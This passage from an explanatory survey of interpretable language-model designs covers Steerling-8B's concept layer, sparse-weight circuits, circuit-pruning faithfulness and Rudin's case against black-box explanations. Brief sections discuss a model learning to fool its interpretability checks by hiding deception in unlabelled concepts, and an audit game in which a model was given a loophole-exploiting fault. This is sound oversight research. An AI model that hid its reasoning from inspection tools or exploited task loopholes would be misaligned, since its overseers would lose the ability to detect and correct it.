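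The clearest setback is the independence loss, which rose by 85% during instruction training and ended up higher than after pretraining. Madsen and colleagues describe this as a decrease, but correctly conclude that the known and self-formed concepts overlap more. They suggest that concepts may be harder to detect in conversations because a user's message and the reply can involve quite different ones. The overlap makes explanations less reliable in the version people would talk to, because a known concept and an unnamed one may share the credit for the same information.

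None of the four measures directly tests for a leak like the one in the tennis report. The independence loss compares the known part with the self-formed part, so it can't detect extra information inside a single known concept. Researchers could look for that with the kind of test Marconato and colleagues describe, by checking whether the strength of "sports" predicts which sport a text is about.

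### Does readability improve with size?

Madsen and colleagues report that models with a concept layer become easier to read as they get larger, contrary to a common worry about larger models. They trained smaller versions, some that write from left to right and some that fill in blanks, and all four measures improved with more computation.

These smaller models cover a limited range. The largest computing budget was about 31 times the smallest, and Steerling used almost 250 times more than the largest. The developers therefore used the trends to predict Steerling's results:

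| Measure | Predicted from computation | Predicted from size and training tokens | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | 2.157 | 0.624 | 1.550 |
| Concept contribution | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment | 3.870 | 3.967 | 3.770 |

Most of the predictions were quite close, but the independence loss was better than one prediction and much worse than the other. Madsen and colleagues emphasise the favourable comparison in their summary, although the method behind the unfavourable one had explained more of the variation among the smaller models. So it is unclear whether Steerling separates its concepts better or worse than the trend implies.

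The result also depends on the measure. Ismail and colleagues had earlier compared models of three sizes and found that larger models were no better at detecting concepts, though independence improved. Together, these results suggest that readability by these measures doesn't deteriorate with size, at least up to 8 billion weights, but the evidence that it steadily improves is weaker.

### How capable is Steerling?

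The table gives average percentage scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Scores for the base models average seven tests taken before instruction training, and scores for the instruct models average six taken afterwards.

| Model | Base model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not given |
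| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that a model can be "both interpretable and competitive". They note that Steerling's base model comes within about 10% of its peers on average, although those peers used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The six peers average 57.8, so the 10% figure is roughly right.

The instruct model does much worse by comparison. Its average of 33.6 is about a quarter below the peers' average of 45.4, and the peers range from 27.9 to 55.4. It scores below DeepSeek 7B, which the base model beats. LLaDA 8B also generates text by filling in blanks, and its instruct version scores 21 points higher than Steerling's, so this method doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. The peers are small open models from 2025 or earlier, far behind the best models of 2026.

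These comparisons can't show how much the concept layer itself lowers performance, because the models differ in training data as well as computation. Steerling's pretraining data contained little mathematics and code, and its developers attribute a fall in some of its scores to an overly difficult training schedule. When they compared otherwise similar models with and without the layer, they found that it lowered performance only slightly, and that the drop didn't grow with scale.

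### Can people read the concepts Steerling forms itself?

Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes how the developers name self-formed concepts. They compare a concept's embedding with each vocabulary token's vector to find the tokens that the concept promotes most. If the top tokens share an obvious theme, they name the concept after it.

The concepts Steerling had formed included British spelling, typographical errors, numbers written as words, and "you" in six languages. Another was broken Unicode, the garbled characters that appear when software misreads a text file. People understand all of these easily, so they are unnatural in at most one of the four senses, which is that they were missing from the developers' list of named concepts.

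Guide Labs reports finding thousands of new concepts, which could still be a small fraction of the 101,196. It also scored the quality of self-formed and known concepts. A *coherence* score, calculated from the model's own numbers, was typically 0.20 to 0.30 for self-formed concepts and 0.35 to 0.45 for known ones, with considerable overlap. A language model rated the other three qualities from 0 to 10. It gave both kinds about 7 or 8 for crispness and 5 to 7 for usefulness, and rated few of either as controversial.

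The calculated score and the language model's ratings therefore give different impressions. The language model was given only each concept's name and top tokens, so its ratings can show whether the name fits those tokens but not whether it describes what the concept does in real texts. People rated the known concepts in a study, but not the self-formed ones.

Top tokens also describe only a concept's effect on the output, while a designer needs to know when the concept becomes active as well. In the football example, the self-formed concept lowers the score of "goal" and raises that of "racket", so a reader might call it "racket sports". But it has the same activation in the football and tennis reports. A reader who knew only the name would wrongly expect it to be inactive in the football report.

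The if-and-only-if test proposed for GPT-4's features would reveal this mistake, but Guide Labs doesn't report running it on the self-formed concepts. Until someone does, the evidence suggests only that people can recognise the typical effects of some self-formed concepts.

The way the embeddings are built gives another reason to doubt that each of these concepts has a separate meaning. To save memory, the developers made all 101,196 embeddings from different mixtures of the same 256 lists of numbers, so many different combinations of concepts could produce the same total contribution. Guide Labs makes a similar criticism of methods that look for concepts in ordinary models, because those methods must choose one of infinitely many ways to divide up a hidden state. Labels help settle the choice for Steerling's known concepts, but its self-formed concepts have no labels.

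### The network underneath

The concept layer contains only about 4% of Steerling's weights. Almost all the rest belong to an ordinary 32-layer network that produces the hidden state, and nothing in the design makes those layers readable. If Steerling answers a sum, its explanation might list "arithmetic" as the main concept behind the answer. The layers below could be adding by rotating around a circle, as the network that Nanda and colleagues studied does, and the explanation would be the same.

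This limits how far a designer can trace a concept in Steerling. They can find the activation of "sports" and calculate its effect on every token, but they can't follow it back through the opaque layers that produce it. In the toy program that learned "hard to say", the designer could trace the concept back to a procedure they had written.

An experiment with *steering*, or changing a model's internal state to control what it writes, suggests that the gap matters. Towards the end of pretraining, Madsen and colleagues added the embedding of a known concept to the hidden states in earlier layers, expecting this to activate the concept and make the model write about it. For about a third of the concepts, the activation stayed near zero however strongly they steered.

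When steering did work, it made the writing worse. On scales from 0 to 2, Mistral scored the steered texts 1.07 for expressing the concept and 0.97 for quality. Texts produced by describing the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59. Madsen and colleagues explain that the model's training had never included this kind of change. After they trained the model to respond to steering, the scores for steered texts rose to 1.25 and 1.06.

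Their explanation is plausible, and the remedy helped. But the initial failure also shows that a list of numbers with a clear meaning in the concept layer may not have the same meaning in earlier layers, so a designer can't assume that the concepts in that layer also describe the steps before it.

### Could the readability be only an appearance?

A LessWrong post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects to training a model on concept labels at all. It calls this an obvious example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the results of the same tool that people use to inspect it. A model trained this way may learn to produce reassuring results while doing its real reasoning elsewhere. The post suggests that Steerling could look interpretable even if the listed concepts had no causal effect on its decisions.

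Guide Labs responds that the concepts feed directly into the token scores, so each concept's effect can be calculated and editing a concept changes the output. The developers also cite the high concept contribution and the test without the residual, which suggest that the model doesn't make its predictions mainly through a side channel.

This is a good answer to the claim that the concepts have no causal effect. Madsen and colleagues' first two conditions, nativeness and agreement, cover this point, and the design largely meets them by construction. But it doesn't address another form of the objection, which is that the variable named "sports" may still leak even though it affects the output, and that the decision to activate it may come from reasoning that no concept describes.

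How serious this risk is depends on what the training rewards. Steerling's concept loss rewards the model for detecting topics in a text, which does little to encourage hiding that a passage is about sport. The risk would be greater if developers penalised a model for activating a concept such as "deception". The model could then reduce the penalty by deceiving people less, or by representing deception in a self-formed concept, in the residual or in the layers below. Madsen and colleagues hope that future training will reward models based on which concepts they use to make decisions, so this version of the problem may arise in practice.

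### Explaining with examples instead of names

Some language models don't need named concepts. PRISM, which Ley and colleagues introduced in 2026, makes each prediction from a small number of *prototypes*, learned patterns that each stand for a group of similar passages in the training data. According to Madsen and colleagues, PRISM combines the prototypes using weights that are never negative, and a reader can look up the training passages behind each prototype. Finding relevant training data this way is about 500 times faster than with a standard method of estimating influence.

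Steerling can also retrieve training passages that resemble its output, using a separate search through 11 billion chunks. Its developers say that the search finds similar passages, which are not necessarily the ones that caused the output. PRISM has a closer link to its training data because it uses its prototypes to calculate its predictions. But PRISM is much smaller than Steerling, and researchers do not yet know whether the approach works as well at 8 billion weights.

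Examples have an advantage over names when a concept is unnatural. A developer who has to name the concept may choose a familiar name that is wrong, whereas a set of passages can be shown without describing it. The reader still has to work out what the passages have in common. This is easy if a prototype stands for dozens of articles about volcanoes, but if the passages seem unrelated, the reader knows where the prediction came from and may still have no idea what the concept is.

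## Language models trained with few connections

Most of the concepts that people can reliably name in Steerling-8B are ones its developers chose in advance. Another design limits how many connections a network can have. Its concepts form during training, and people then have to work out what they are. This is closer to the June 2024 proposal, but it doesn't meet premise 2 in the strict sense, because no part of the network has a known role before training. The designers hope that each part will be simple enough for someone to discover its role afterwards.

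### Superposition

A *neuron* in a network combines its weighted inputs into a single number. Neurons in language models often respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to label with a single concept. A common explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern of activity across several neurons.

Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts, A, B and C. The network could use the pattern (1, 0) for A, (−0.5, 0.87) for B and (−0.5, −0.87) for C. To check for a concept, a later part of the network multiplies the neurons' activity by that concept's pattern, entry by entry, and adds the results. If only A is present, A scores 1 and the other two score −0.5, so the answer is clear. If A and B are both present, the neurons' activity is (0.5, 0.87), and A and B each score only about 0.5. The scheme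 works well when concepts rarely occur together, but the first neuron responds to all three, so it can't be labeled with a single concept.

If superposition is the main problem, a network with more neurons and fewer connections might not need it. But researchers disagree about how tangled ordinary networks are. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that they could describe a model's computations about as compactly with its ordinary neurons as with features from sparse autoencoders, the usual tools for untangling networks.

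### Keeping one weight in a thousand

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero. A zero weight has no effect, so it amounts to a missing connection. The models resemble GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and learned from Python code that other language models had written.

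After every training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in each part of the network, ignoring plus and minus signs, and set the rest to zero. With a limit of two, weights of 0.8, −0.6, 0.1 and 0.05 would become 0.8, −0.6, 0 and 0. A weight set to zero could return if a later step made it large enough. The limit started high and fell over roughly the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was not zero.

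Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks to find out whether these models were easier to understand. In each task, the model reads some Python code and chooses between two next tokens. For example, it might have to track whether a variable holds a set or a piece of text, or whether the current line belongs to a "for" loop or a "while" loop.

The researchers then searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do each task. They divided the model into *nodes*, which are single neurons or channels through which a layer reads or writes information. An *edge* is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. They froze as many nodes as possible at their average activity, so that those nodes no longer responded to the input, while keeping the loss on the task at 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. The nodes that remained active and the edges between them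 form the *circuit*.

Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that were equally good overall at predicting code. In a dense model, nearly all the weights are nonzero. Gao and colleagues also did the reverse test, freezing only the nodes in a circuit. Performance on the task fell sharply, so the model needed those nodes.

### The quote-closing circuit

Python code can mark a piece of text with single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark must match the opening one. The model's circuit for choosing the closing mark works in three steps:

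1. In the first layer, one neuron is active on an opening mark of either kind. Gao and colleagues call it a quote detector. A second neuron, the quote type classifier, is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later layer contains an *attention head*, a component that copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. It compares a *query* from the current token with a *key* from each earlier token, and copies a *value* mainly from the tokens whose keys match best. In this circuit the key comes from the quote detector and the value comes from the quote type classifier, so the head finds the opening mark and copies its type.
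3. If the copied value is positive, the model predicts a double mark. If it is negative, the model predicts a single mark.

The researchers drew the whole circuit, which has 12 nodes and 9 edges, in one diagram. The names also pass McDermott's test, because someone who had never seen the name "quote detector" could work out what the neuron does by checking which tokens activate it.

The diagram covers only this task, however. The four main components have 41 edges, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Only some of its nodes kept the same meaning across all the training text. The description also treats the query as constant. This simplification is good but not exact, since replacing the query with a constant throughout the training text increased the loss by about 18% as much as removing it did.

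### The bracket-counting circuit

A Python list starts with an opening square bracket and ends with a closing one. When one list sits inside another, two closing brackets often appear side by side. In this task, the model must predict whether one or two closing brackets come next.

The circuit first detects opening brackets. An attention head then averages the detector's activity over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is above a threshold. If it is, the model predicts two closing brackets. Gao and colleagues call the average "nesting depth", but it measures the share of tokens that are opening brackets.

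The difference matters for long lists. The table uses invented numbers and a threshold of 0.15.

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Model predicts | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One | One |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two | Two |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One | Two |
| Simple list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | Two | One |

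Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of mistake from the circuit, then wrote code that caused them. The long lists caused mistakes in the complete model as well as the circuit, and also in dense models of similar ability, so the weakness isn't unique to sparse models.

This is the best example so far of premise 3. The model's concept matches the human idea of nesting depth on short lists but not on long ones, so its boundary is shifted. A designer could predict where the concept would fail by following the calculation, but not by trusting the concept's name.

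The simplified circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but its components have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The researchers also left out 59 neurons and attention channels with another 1,217 edges, and adjusted the strength of some nodes to compensate for parts they had removed as redundant. They doubt that anyone could easily trace this circuit without knowing which task to look for.

The researchers examined only one other circuit in detail, and their explanation of it is partial. The circuit tracks whether a variable named "current" holds a set or a piece of text. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code first gives it a value. When the name appears again, a second head uses the name to find that place and copies the type from there.

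### The cost of sparsity

Gao and colleagues chose these three circuits because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. In a comment on a forum post by the paper's first author (leogao, 2025), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method could scale to the circuits behind a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve many more neurons and attention channels.

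Sparsity also makes the models less capable. When the researchers kept a model's size fixed and removed more weights, its circuits shrank but it became worse at predicting code. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights led to both smaller circuits and better predictions. However, the researchers struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, still describes this as a challenge.

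Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models with comparable abilities. Part of the reason is that AI chips get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse network's few nonzero weights are scattered among zeros. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits built for blocks can do about 16 times as many operations per second as the rest of the chip. Better software might reduce the gap, but Gao and colleagues think sparse models will never match dense ones in efficiency and are unlikely to reach the abilities of the best models.

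Their longer-term aim is more modest. In the forum post, leogao hopes to train a fully interpretable model roughly as capable as GPT-3, which could help researchers develop a general theory of how such systems think. This would still be a huge advance because large parts of the existing sparse models' computation remain unexplained, as OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges.

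### Bridges to ordinary models

Most people will keep using dense models, so Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with *bridges*, one before each main step of the computation, which translate hidden states from the dense model to the sparse one and back. Training rewarded good predictions when a computation started in one model, passed through a bridge and finished in the other.

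In one test, the models read code that opened with a double quotation mark. The researchers changed the sparse model's quote-type channel to the value it would have for a single mark, and used a bridge to make the matching change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close with a single mark. In a second test, they edited a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon. This also had the expected effect on the dense model, but a weaker one.

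These results suggest that the dense model has something corresponding to the sparse model's concept, but they don't show that the two models calculate the answer in the same way. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. They suggest training bridged sparse models on narrow but important subjects, such as deception, instead of trying to explain everything a large model does.

### Can pruning invent a circuit?

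In February 2026, Jacob Drori replicated the main experiment with models trained on simple stories. The tasks were to choose "he" or "she" to match a name, to choose "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, and to decide whether a sentence should end with a question mark. On the two pronoun tasks, sparse models usually had smaller circuits than the dense model. On the question task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was less. The circuits looked understandable, as in the original study.

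Drori then tested whether the circuits were faithful to the complete model. The results were worrying:

- **A nonsense task.** Drori changed the first task so that the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A language model has no reason to learn this rule, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got more than 95% of the answers right. The normal task needed about 10.
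- **Missing steps.** In the complete model, an attention head looked back at the name before the model chose a pronoun. The circuit contained the same head, but there it paid equal attention to every word. The circuit still worked because it kept only values that were strongly active on names.
- **Changed meanings.** One node was active on male names in the complete model but on female names in the circuit. Another detected questions in the circuit but not in the complete model.
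- **Different mistakes.** In a sentence such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", the right pronoun depends on the first name. The examples used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. When both people had the same gender, the complete model was still right 81% of the time. Drori pruned it 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 attempts produced a circuit that met the target. Many of those circuits were almost always wrong when the genders matched.

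Freezing a node changes the input to every node that depends on it. With thousands of nodes, a search can find a combination of changes that produces the right answer by a method the complete model never uses. The network also rescales its hidden states at several points. When pruning makes them smaller, rescaling amplifies whatever remains, so a few nodes can have an unusually large effect. When Drori prevented this amplification, the circuits became much larger, but their predictions weren't always more realistic.

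In the original method, Gao and colleagues froze nodes at their average activity, but Drori set them to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits. Drori later suspected that using averages might have produced more faithful circuits, though a simple pronoun task would have required about 100 nodes. The nonsense result therefore doesn't prove that the original circuits are wrong.

It does refute the idea that a small circuit with low loss must show how a model works. Gao and colleagues had already warned that their tests of faithfulness were imperfect. A stricter test would replace the value of each supposedly irrelevant node with values it had taken on other texts, and in early experiments this test was much harder for their circuits to pass.

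This criticism weakens the case for the bracket-counting circuit less than for most others. The researchers used the circuit to predict an unexpected failure, then found that failure in the complete model. An invented circuit could make a correct prediction by luck, but a correct prediction is much stronger evidence than the circuit's size. Drori emphasises that the replication found a flaw in the pruning method and provides little evidence about whether sparse training itself is promising.

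Nobody has yet established whether the 16-fold reduction would hold with a better pruning method. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) gives one reason for caution. It limited the rescaling problem and compared circuits that matched their complete models equally well. Image classifiers with 70% or 90% of their weights removed had slightly larger circuits than the original, which used 15% of its nodes for a typical category. But Zhang removed the weights after ordinary training, so these networks might not have reorganised as a network trained to be sparse would.

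Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found a related problem in models that complete short logical proofs. A dense model and a sparse one seemed to use many of the same attention heads, but the overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke ties between equally scored heads at random instead of by a fixed rule. A claim that two models share a circuit can therefore depend on how ties are broken, which many readers would not think to check.

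### Testing individual weights

Researchers can avoid the pruning problem by studying one weight at a time across ordinary text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (July 2026) asked whether a short description could predict when a weight matters.

The researchers set a weight to zero and recorded where in the text the model's predictions changed most. They gave those passages to a language model, which wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions, each a short program that predicts whether the weight should matter at a given token. For one weight in the model from Gao and colleagues, the description was that it matters when the current word is "import" or "from".

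A good description has to work in both directions. *Recovery* is the share of the damage that disappears when the researchers restore the weight only where the description applies. *Inverse* is the share that disappears when they restore it everywhere else. The score is

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring it only where the description applies leaves an increase of 0.0001, so recovery is 90%. Restoring it only in the other places leaves an increase of 0.0008, so inverse is 20%. The score is the smaller of recovery (0.9) and one minus inverse (0.8), so it is 0.8. A weight passes if it scores at least 0.75 and its description covers at most half of the text. This test is close to the if-and-only-if test proposed for GPT-4's features, but it applies to a weight's effect on the output instead of a feature's activity.

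The researchers then tested each description on text that the language model hadn't seen. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed on one new sample and the percentage that reliably passed across ten.

| Model | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, from Drori | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, from Drori | 9.0% | 1.5% |
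| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The comparison between Drori's two models is the most informative because they have the same architecture and training text. A weight in the sparse model was about six times as likely to pass the stricter test as a weight in the other model. This is good evidence that sparse training makes individual parts easier to describe, and the evidence doesn't depend on the pruning method that Drori criticised.

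Still, about 85% of the nonzero weights failed even in the best model. Some have so little effect that their results are mostly noise. Others may have a clear meaning that the descriptions can't express, because the descriptions are programs based only on particular words and their neighbours. They can't be used to check whether a phrase refers to a person, for example. A weight involved in an alien concept would also fail, so the test can't distinguish alien concepts from ordinary ones that need a richer description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also point out that describing when a weight matters doesn't explain what it does.

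Looking at weights can still reveal detail that a neuron's label leaves out. One neuron in the model from Gao and colleagues seemed to detect numbers, and its nine incoming weights mattered in different cases, including numbers with one, two or three digits.

### Attempts at larger models

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse model the size of GPT-2 Small, with about 27 million nonzero weights in its main layers. The circuits they found worked reasonably well on two of four language tasks. On the other two, disabling the supposed circuit hardly affected the model's performance or even improved it, so the model can't have relied on that circuit.

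This was a fairly weak test of the original idea, because about a third of the weights in those layers were nonzero, compared with 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest earlier models. It still suggests that researchers can't scale up simply by allowing more connections. Yan and colleagues had more success rewriting the weights of an existing dense model as combinations of sparse ones, which gave working circuits on all four tasks.

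Other kinds of sparsity have scaled further. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) limited how often tokens exchange information instead of how many weights a model has. Their extra training cut these exchanges in OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, to 0.44% of the possible ones, while its loss rose only from 2.24 to 2.29. Circuits in their sparser models had up to 100 times fewer connections between components. But the components are still dense, so a designer can more easily see where information goes but may not know what it means.

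### Were the concepts human?

Nearly all the concepts researchers have identified in these models are familiar: quotation marks, opening brackets, numbers and the word "import". In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) found the same in a small model trained on children's stories. Their model limits the number of active neurons instead of connections, with only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer active at a time. Each of the 20 randomly chosen neurons they examined matched a recognisable concept, such as loud noises, planning verbs or the moral at the end of a story.

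The random selection makes this better evidence than a few hand-picked circuits. But GPT-4 wrote the stories to be simple, and a model can predict them well with categories people already use. The Python experiments have the same limitation. People invented the language, wrote the 20 tasks and knew the rule that determined each answer. Any circuit that reliably closes quotation marks has to keep track of which mark opened the text, so researchers were likely to find a familiar concept there.

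Simple tasks can still reveal an unfamiliar method, as they did with the network that added numbers on a circle and the bracket counter that used an average where a person would count. But these tasks are unlikely to reveal a category that people lack, because a person had to understand the categories to write the tasks. They also don't require a model to represent anything about itself, so they provide no evidence about reflective concepts.

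Any unfamiliar concepts in the models are more likely to be in the parts researchers haven't explained. In circuits for harder tasks, Gao and colleagues found concepts spread over several nodes that also had other functions. They hope wider networks would separate the concepts, but consider it possible that more capable models do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

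## Building readable systems or explaining opaque ones

Premise 4 is that present methods don't produce an AI whose every concept links to an internal part that its designer understands. That still seems true. An opaque network does most of the computation in Steerling-8B, and most weights in the sparse models still have no reliable description. But the conclusion of the June 2024 argument is that engineers should build such an AI, and this also depends on nobody being able to learn to read ordinary networks well enough. Researchers were already debating whether to build readable systems or explain opaque ones before language models came into wide use.

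### Rudin's argument against explanations

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for building readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. A *black box* is a model that people can't follow, either because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin mainly objects to fitting a second, simpler model to imitate the black box and calling the result an explanation. If the second model were completely faithful to the black box, it could replace it, so an explanation of this kind must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, a user can't tell whether their own case is among the other 10%.

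Even an accurate imitation can mislead. COMPAS is a secret scoring system that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that the model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that uses race could imitate COMPAS fairly well even if COMPAS does not use race.

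Rudin's alternative for this task is a list of three rules that an algorithm learned from data. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, this list and COMPAS had similar error rates. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of these entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake.

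This argument is strong against imitation models but weaker against the methods Nanda and colleagues used on the addition network. Their explanation describes steps inside the network, and they tested it by removing those steps. It is also much shorter than the list of weights and still almost exactly right, so a faithful explanation doesn't have to be as complicated as the thing it explains.

Rudin also denies that readable models must be less accurate. Often, many models predict a dataset about equally well. Rudin calls this group of models a *Rashomon set*, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The larger and more varied the set, the more likely it is to include a model simple enough to read.

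Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, traces these large sets to noise. Whether a released prisoner is arrested again depends partly on chance, and a complicated model tends to fit chance patterns in its training data. Modellers therefore have to use simpler models, many of which do about equally well. A photograph of a chair, by contrast, always contains a chair, so a complicated network can keep improving by using more detail. Rudin counts vision and language as problems without noise and accepts that enormously complex networks dominate both.

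Language doesn't fit neatly into this division, because the same opening words can continue in many ways. But the theory gives no reason to expect a small, readable model could match today's language models. Rudin's conclusion therefore applies much better to bail decisions than to general-purpose AI.

The same limit affects Rudin's proposed rule for high-stakes decisions, which would forbid a black box wherever a readable model performs equally well. For language models, this rule would currently forbid very little. A weaker version, which would make companies report how well readable alternatives perform, could be more useful because buyers would learn how much capability they gain by accepting an opaque model.

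### Equally good models with contradictory explanations

A large Rashomon set also causes a problem, because equally accurate models can give different explanations and decisions. Suppose one bank's model approves anyone who earns more than £40,000, and another's approves anyone whose home is worth more than £200,000. If everyone in the training data meets both conditions or neither, the models are equally accurate. They explain the same refusal differently, one by low income and the other by low home value. An applicant who earns £50,000 and has a home worth £150,000 gets a loan from the first bank but not the second.

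*Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) reports that equally good models often disagree in this way about how much each input matters. Both banks' explanations are correct because each describes that bank's own model. They conflict only if someone treats them as explanations of who repays loans. Building readable models lets a bank see which rule its model uses, but it doesn't remove this kind of disagreement.

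A more troubling possibility is that a single network has several explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) investigated this with networks that compute simple logical functions and are small enough for researchers to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also matched the network's internal activity, so the usual tests couldn't establish that it was using one rather than another.

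One response is to accept any explanation that lets people predict and change the network's behaviour. This may be enough for a tiny network if people can check every input. In a large model, two explanations could make the same predictions in every test but differ on a new case, which is how a concept with a shifted boundary causes problems. A built-in explanation has an advantage here. Steerling's concept contributions are the sums that produce its scores, so that step has no competing explanation, though the layers below it may have many.

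### Five ways to build in readability

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) sorts attempts to build readable language models into five families. It counts a design as readable from the inside only if its readable parts lie on the path to the output, so that changing them changes the answer.

| Family | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
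| Functional transparency | Each operation has a clear mathematical meaning, such as one curve per input | The model can express less and is slower to train |
| Concept alignment | Variables correspond to concepts that people have named | The model may lose information that the named concepts leave out |
| Representational decomposability | Different factors, such as the senses of a word, have separate places in the hidden state | Separating them is hard without many labels |
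| Explicit modularisation | A router sends each input to a few specialised modules | Routing makes training more complicated |
| Latent sparsity | Training leaves only a few parts or connections active | Too much sparsity makes training harder and can weaken the model |

Steerling belongs to the second family and OpenAI's sparse models to the fifth. The families differ in what a designer knows beforehand. Named concepts have an intended meaning from the start, while sparsity and modules only make it easier to look for meanings later. None of the five guarantees that a designer will be able to read an unfamiliar concept.

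Some advocates of building readable systems also propose a way to avoid building systems they don't understand. They would start with a small system that people definitely understand and make it slightly larger. Before training the new version, they would predict what it will learn and how quickly. If the prediction failed, they would return to the theory instead of building something larger. They would take smaller steps as the system approached human ability.

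A team that follows this method has to show that its understanding passes a test at every model size, so it can't just tell a plausible story about a finished model. Guide Labs did something similar, with mixed success, when it used small models to forecast Steerling's readability scores, but it forecast only overall scores. Predicting which concepts a model will form is much harder, and probably depends as much on knowing the training data as on knowing the design.

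The method is also slow, and it works only if other developers are willing to wait or the readable system keeps up with theirs.

### Why many researchers explain opaque models anyway

The most capable AI systems are opaque, and more than a billion people already use AI. A readable system that arrives in ten years can't help anyone check a model running today. Replacing an existing model also means paying to train a new one, and a company that chose a weaker but more readable design would risk losing customers to competitors that didn't.

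In the 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes a race between AI models' abilities and people's understanding of them. He expects AI to keep advancing quickly whatever anyone does. He hopes for something like a medical scan that would reveal a model's tendency to lie or seek power before its release. Developers could scan the model again after each attempt to correct it, as doctors do to check whether a treatment is working.

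Anthropic has tried a small version of this. One team deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and other teams tried to find out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is encouraging, although the investigators knew there was a fault to find.

Unnatural abstractions give researchers a further reason to study opaque models, because a readable model would leave out any pattern that nobody can interpret. Rudin suggests that if a hidden pattern is important enough for a black box to use, a readable model might find it too. But the readable model must be able to express the pattern in a form its users can interpret, or it loses whatever the pattern contributed. Researchers found AlphaZero's surprising chess concepts because they studied a network that had been free to form them. A designer who imposes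 familiar concepts at the start might never learn that others exist.

Researchers who explain an opaque model may have to start again with every release, because each new version may contain different concepts.

### Sparse autoencoders

The main tool for finding concepts in an ordinary language model is the *sparse autoencoder*. It is a small extra network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few *features*, chosen from a very long list. Each feature has a direction, which is a list of numbers as long as the hidden state. If x is the hidden state, d₁, d₂ and so on are the directions, and z₁, z₂ and so on measure how active each feature is, then

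x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Nearly all the z values are zero for any one token. Training adjusts the directions and the rule that sets the z values to make the total as close as possible to x while keeping few features active.

In the earlier example of superposition, when concepts A and B are both present, the two neurons hold (0.5, 0.87), the sum of the two concepts' patterns. An autoencoder that has learned the separate patterns can rewrite this as one unit of A plus one of B, which recovers the concepts. But another autoencoder might learn a single feature with the direction (0.5, 0.87), which reproduces the hidden state just as well with one active feature instead of two. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't prove that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts.

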